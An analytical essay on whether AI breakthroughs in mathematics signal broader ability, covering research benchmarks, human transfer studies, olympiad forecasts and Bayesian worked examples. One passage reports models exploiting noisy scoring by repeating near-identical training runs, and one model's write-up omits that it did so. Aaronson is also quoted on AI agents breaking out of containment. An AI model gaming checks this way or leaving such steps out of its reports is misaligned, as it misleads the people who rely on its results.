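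A checklist can also miss serious errors. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for a memo that seriously misstates the source documents, even if it meets every criterion. With this rule and a different panel of AI judges, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15.0% of tasks and Muse Wonder Full 13.1%, the reverse of their order in the table. Muse Wonder Full made about ten times as many serious misstatements as GPT-6.2 Astra. Rewarding a model only for meeting the checklist would not train it to avoid them.

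### Research: designing experiments

Research on AI is a closer parallel to mathematical research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight tasks, the tested model decided what to try, for example in selecting training data, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The budget was 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task was used as the standard.

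The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

Both times are for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

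The same experiments can give two such different rates because progress on a task usually slows with time. Suppose the expert reaches 90 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40. One model takes 40 hours to reach 90, twice as long as the expert, so its multiplier is 0.5. A better model reaches 100 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2, and it has 111 points after 40 hours. Its final score is 23% higher than the first model's, but its multiplier is four times as high. Research skill is therefore improving very fast if the goal is to save computing time, but fairly steadily if the goal is to get better results.

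TasteVal's tasks are deliberately easy to check, so they can't show by themselves how models handle research that isn't. But Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without telling the model how they would score its work:

| Model | Multiplier with scoring visible | Multiplier with scoring hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score comes close to removing one of mathematics' advantages while keeping everything else the same. It cut both models' multipliers by at least half. But the newer model was eight times as efficient as the older one when the score was visible, and more than nine times as efficient when it was hidden. Hiding the score therefore lowered the multipliers without slowing their improvement, as Todd would predict. If the multiplier doubles every three months, halving it amounts to a delay of about three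 months. With only two models and four tasks, though, even the drop in the multipliers could be due to chance.

### Research: inventing a method

Models did much worse when they had to invent a new way to train AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time. The standard for comparison was a technique that has a model learn from its own mistakes, taken from a recent paper neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

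This task is only loosely verifiable. It has a numerical score, but each check requires a training run, and the result varies by chance. Both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical runs. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention its own. Repeating a check gains nothing in Lean, because the same proof always gets the same result.

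The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye think models would have done far worse a year earlier. They could not use newer models to measure the rate of progress, because those models had probably seen the paper in training. Even so, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match the original result, so carrying out the idea was also difficult.

TasteVal gives no clear evidence about invention either. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the tested models' final submissions, and it found none with a truly new component. It also found none among the human experts' submissions, so these tasks may not have required one.

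### Research: choosing the question

TasteVal gave the models their research problems. Other tests examine whether models can recognise or find a good problem, and there the results are weaker:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50% and the estimated agreement among researchers is 77%. With so few pairs, Fable 5 may have done only slightly better than guessing.
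- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This method would also mark down an excellent idea that nobody else had.

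These tests are too new to show how quickly the gap is closing. Training AI to close it may be hard, because the value of a research question can take years to become clear, and researchers disagree about it in the meantime. Mathematics has no advantage here, because Lean can't check whether a theorem was worth proving.

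## What should a forecaster infer from a mathematics spike?

When a model solves a famous mathematics problem, a forecaster learns a lot about its mathematical ability but little about its other abilities, because developers train models so heavily on mathematics. Success at a task that nobody trained the model for is much better evidence of general ability. A mathematics spike could still matter a great deal, because a model good at mathematics may help researchers build better AI.

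### Why the inference is tempting

In people, skill in mathematics is a sign of wider ability. The average correlation between mental tests is about 0.5, so people who are two standard deviations above average in mathematics will, on average, be one standard deviation above average on another test, ahead of about 84% of the population. An employer who knows only that an applicant won an olympiad medal can reasonably expect that person to learn an unrelated job quickly.

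Experiments give little support to one possible explanation for the correlation, that studying mathematics teaches people to think. Educators have made this claim since Plato. *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (Thorndike, 1924) tested the general ability of more than 8,000 American pupils at the start and end of a school year and compared pupils who took different subjects. The choice of subject made little difference. Pupils who began with high scores gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike concluded that subjects such as mathematics seemed to produce good thinkers mainly because good thinkers took them.

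Later studies found some transfer, but mostly to closely related skills. *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Undergraduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman and Nisbett, 1990) tested American students in their first and fourth years at university. Students of psychology and social science became much better at statistical reasoning, such as noticing that a sample is too small. Students of natural science and the humanities improved mainly at reasoning with "if" statements, and those who took more mathematics courses tended to improve more.

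In *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, Attridge and Inglis (2013) followed English sixth-formers studying either mathematics or literature and tested how they reasoned about "if" statements. The mathematics students got better at rejecting invalid inferences. Given the rule "if it rains, the match is off", an example would be concluding that it is raining because the match is off. They did not get better at the valid inference that it is not raining if the match is on. So a year of advanced mathematics changed how they reasoned about "if" statements, but it did not make them more logical in every respect, even on a topic this close to proof.

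*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviews research on training in chess, music and memory. Many studies had reported benefits for school subjects or general ability, but these shrank toward zero in the better experiments, where the comparison group also did something new and engaging. Good chess players tend to score well on tests of general ability, but chess lessons don't seem to be the reason.

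People with high general ability learn mathematics and other things more easily, so mathematical skill can be good evidence of general ability even if learning mathematics does little to improve that ability.

### Why machines may be different

A developer can give a model mathematical skill without the general reasoning ability that usually leads to it in people, as happened with Deep Blue and chess. AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements, which would take a person over 4,500 years to work through at ten minutes each, eight hours a day.

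The correlation of 0.5 was measured in people, who have similar brains and broadly similar schooling, so it is no evidence about a system outside that population. Scores correlate even more strongly among language models, but those models came from developers who improved many abilities together. A forecaster can reasonably expect the same pattern in the next model built that way, but has little reason to expect it in one whose developer has just put most of its effort into mathematics.

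The human studies don't show that transfer is impossible in machines. Jacob Hilton, an AI alignment researcher, writes in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025) that specialised mathematical ability seems to transfer little in people, and that transfer is generally much worse in machine learning. But training a small model on logic puzzles improved its mathematics nearly as much as training it on mathematics did, and the human studies report no comparable result.

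### What forecasters expected

Many people once thought that expert mathematics would require artificial general intelligence (AGI). Daniel Reeves, who writes a newsletter about AGI, set up a prediction market called *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, where he wrote that he had believed this until recently. He added that people used to think the same about grandmaster-level chess, and that until 2022 he had been sure that common sense and explaining jokes required AGI too.

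Such lists make people complain that sceptics keep raising the standard for AGI. One trader on Reeves's market explained it more charitably, saying that the idea of AGI has stayed roughly the same, but abilities that seemed to require it turned out to be easier.

#### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the one they found. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. OpenAI's and Google's models reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

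Unusually, Christiano had also written down in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating gold as about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. He expected to change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems.

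Christiano lost on the medal but was right about the hardest problem, which he had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving. His rule was to count problem 6 as the hardest, but to use problem 3 instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, which neither gold-medal model solved.

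He had half expected that a program could win gold without solving the hardest problems. In people, he noted, the two go closely together, but for machines the relationship looked noisy, because a program could win the medal on an easy set of problems. A commenter who had served on the jury of another olympiad gave the 2015 contest as an example. A program with special methods for geometry, equations and the like might have scored 35 points there without coming close to solving the last problem. The two language models scored the same total in 2025.

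#### Which results would be informative?

Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, Greg Burnham explained in a piece for Epoch AI what different results would mean. He warned against reading much into medals, because the score needed for gold depends on how hard the problems are for people, and different problems are hard for AI systems.

| Result | Burnham's probability | What he thought it would show |
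|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Probably nothing new, since it could grind through the problems |
| AlphaProof finds a creative solution | 5% | A new ability |
| A language model solves three problems | 60% | Better proof-writing |
| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | At least a leap in proof-writing, and possibly much more |

Burnham cared most about creativity because it is relevant to how far a system can go beyond its training. He thought breakthroughs in other fields would become more likely if AI could find new ideas in mathematics. But the score doesn't measure creativity, so someone would have to look at each problem and how the system had solved it.

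The event given a 5% chance in the last row then happened, because both models solved problem 3. Burnham nevertheless concluded in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the results were not very informative. Problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest, but this one could be solved with the obvious approach. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. AI had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The contest had no problem of intermediate difficulty, where a solution would have been new evidence of progress.

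The proofs supported this. One step in Problem 1 takes a single sentence for anyone who can picture removing a line from the edge of a triangle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham saw a real advance only in reliability, as each model wrote five proofs without a gap in a single submission. He thought this reliability could matter well beyond mathematics, in work where experts recognise a good answer but no program can check it.

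Burnham's forecast held up in substance even though it was wrong as worded, because "solves problem 3" was a poor proxy that year for "solves something very hard".

#### Faster than expected

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress had been much faster than predicted.

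Forecasters were further off on the Riemann hypothesis. The Metaculus forecast put a solution in the 2040s in July 2026, and in 2035 just before the announcement in November. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. According to Williams, a panel of forecasters with outstanding records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

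These errors show that people are bad at predicting how fast AI will progress in mathematics, but not which of their beliefs was wrong. Someone who thought that resolving the Riemann hypothesis would need AGI, and that AGI was far off, can now give up either belief.

Hilton's forecast was more accurate about the order of events. He thought it plausible that for several years AI would be vastly better than people at mathematics and still worse at most office jobs. So far things look roughly that way, but nobody has shown that a model meets his standard for mathematics. The AI would have to prove or disprove, within hours, anything for which a human mathematician could find a proof in ten years.

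Reeves's market is on almost the same question. To qualify, an AI must be able to solve any problem that fits on a sheet of paper and that a team of Fields medallists could solve, but it doesn't need taste in choosing problems. If AGI comes first, the market is void, and otherwise it runs to the end of 2029. Traders put the chance at 19% in October 2025, before the famous results of 2026. Those results make that figure look far too low, but they may not meet the market's terms by themselves. Reeves foresaw an AI that solves a famous open problem and still gets stuck on problems that amateurs can do. In that case, he would ask whether a person with the same abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time, or at least the greatest problem-solver.

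Reeves had largely stopped treating mathematics as a sign of AGI by December 2025. In a newsletter that month titled *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, he argued that AI will beat people at any task with clear enough criteria for success.

### Two readings of 2026

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, thinks that people who want to wait for more evidence are fooling themselves. Twenty years ago, he writes, he and his most sceptical colleagues dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world by saying that there would be plenty of warning. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems. By September 2026, both had happened. Aaronson says he is only applying the sceptics' own standard, and that if he had seen the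 news of those weeks in 2006, he would have agreed that it looked like the start of runaway AI progress.

A warning sign is useless if people explain it away whenever it appears. One such sign would be an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that if an AI ever proved the hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs "will be the least of our problems".

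But people chose these signs before they knew how AI would produce them. In 2006 nobody was planning to train a general-purpose model on millions of mathematics problems with automatic rewards. Learning that developers produced the sign this way is a legitimate reason to interpret it differently, just as learning how Deep Blue worked was a reason to interpret its chess differently. This objection doesn't apply to the other half of Aaronson's case, since nobody was trying to train agents to escape.

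In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) accepts that the results are a great achievement but denies that superintelligence is close. He thinks mathematics was always going to suit machines because, like chess, it follows formal rules. People also gave the models the problems and the earlier work on them. The rest of science depends on experiments, whose results AI can't work out in advance, and studies things such as mountains and societies, which nobody can derive from axioms.

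Frank's comparison with chess proves less than he wants it to. Computers have been able to follow the rules of logic for decades without solving the Riemann hypothesis, because the hard part is choosing among countless legal steps. Language models have also nearly caught up with professional forecasters, whose subject has no formal rules. Frank's point about experiments is stronger, because a proof isn't evidence about how a model would do in a laboratory. Despite its mathematical ability, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at tests in the life sciences.

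Williams leaves open whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis means that superintelligence is near or that we live in a strange world where AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

### A worked example

Some of this disagreement comes down to a few probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is undecided between two explanations of why models' scores rise together: a single shared ability, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time. Each new result changes the odds by this rule:

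new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if ability is shared) / (chance of the result if abilities are separate)

All the numbers below are invented.

| Result | Chance if shared | Chance if separate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a famous open problem after heavy training in mathematics | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Succeeds at an unfamiliar task that nobody trained it for | 60% | 10% | 6 |
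| Fails at that unfamiliar task | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |

The forecaster starts with a 50% probability of a shared ability. The theorem raises this only to 53%, because intensive training would probably have produced the theorem with or without it. Success at the unfamiliar task then raises the probability to 87%, while failure lowers it to 33%.

More theorems would do little to help a forecaster decide between the two explanations, because they come from the same model and the same training. Once the model has solved one famous problem, both explanations predict that it will solve others, so the tenth theorem adds almost no evidence for either. Multiplying the odds by 1.125 ten times would take the probability to 76%, but that calculation treats the ten results as independent.

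In 2006, Aaronson's colleagues might have given AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem if it had a shared general ability, and a 1% chance if it did not. On those figures, a solution multiplies the odds that AI has a shared general ability by 20, which raises a probability of 50% to 95%. Aaronson asks people to keep to judgements like these. But someone who now thinks that heavy training could have produced the same theorem without a shared ability will raise the 1%, and the solution will then change the probability much less.

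The 10% for the unfamiliar task is just as sensitive to assumptions. If the developer may have trained the model on something similar, success becomes more likely under both explanations, say 70% and 50%, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.4. This is why the date of a test matters. The models' failure at the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026 is stronger evidence than their high scores later that year, after developers had months to prepare. Success at the simulated robot tasks is closer to the case in the second row of the table.

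To make a forecast, the forecaster also needs to say what each explanation implies. Suppose the chance that AI will match experts within two years at some job that is hard to check is 80% if ability is shared and 30% if abilities are separate. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the forecast is 55% before the theorem and 56% after it.

### If mathematics speeds up AI research

So far the example treats the theorem only as a sign of other abilities, but a model's mathematical ability could also help produce them. If that ability speeds up AI research, researchers may soon build systems that are better at everything, even if the model that proved the theorem could do nothing else.

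Yudkowsky worries about an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis because he thinks the methods behind it should extend to other testable tasks, including improving AI. Häggström argues that mathematical ability overlaps heavily with the ability to do AI research. He also reports a reply from Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares to people who say the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than expected. Soares said that, if so, finding far more efficient ways to build AI may also be easier than expected.

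Suppose that such a speed-up would raise the chance of expert performance within two years from 80% to 90% if ability is shared, and from 30% to 60% if abilities are separate:

| What the forecaster has seen | Chance that ability is shared | Forecast without a speed-up | Forecast with a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem only | 53% | 56% | 76% |
| Theorem, then success at the unfamiliar task | 87% | 74% | 86% |
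| Theorem, then failure at the unfamiliar task | 33% | 47% | 70% |

The result on the unfamiliar task changes the forecast by 27 points if mathematics doesn't speed up AI research, but by only 16 if it does. With a speed-up, the forecast is 70% even if the model fails outside mathematics. A forecaster who has seen only the theorem and gives the speed-up a 40% chance should forecast 64%. Nearly all of the rise from 55% comes from the possible speed-up, and very little from what can be learned about the model from the theorem.

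Hilton deliberately left this possibility out of his forecast. A commenter replied that the forecast might depend heavily on that exclusion. The commenter thought an AI far better than people at everything that is easy to check could probably do much of the coding in AI research and run some small experiments. Fully automating research engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast, the commenter thought, but it would also require skill at some work that is harder to check.

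The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the research a mathematician can do. If mathematics takes up a tenth of the work and AI does it instantly, the other nine-tenths still takes as long as before, so research goes only about 1.1 times as fast. If AI also does the programming instantly, and the two together take up three-quarters of the work, research goes four times as fast. Hilton makes a similar point about the experimental sciences, where a lack of theorems rarely holds people up.

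AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, was an early example of the direct effect. It has found new results in mathematics, and Reeves notes that it was also expected to speed up some of Google's own AI training by about 1%. He had wondered whether this was the beginning of self-improving AI and later thought the idea premature, but he compares dismissing the speedup to ignoring the first few hundred Covid infections. Although a single 1% gain hardly matters, 70 in a row would double the speed.

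Testing models directly on AI research is a better guide to how much they will speed it up than seeing them prove another theorem. So far, models have done much better at choosing experiments than at inventing methods.
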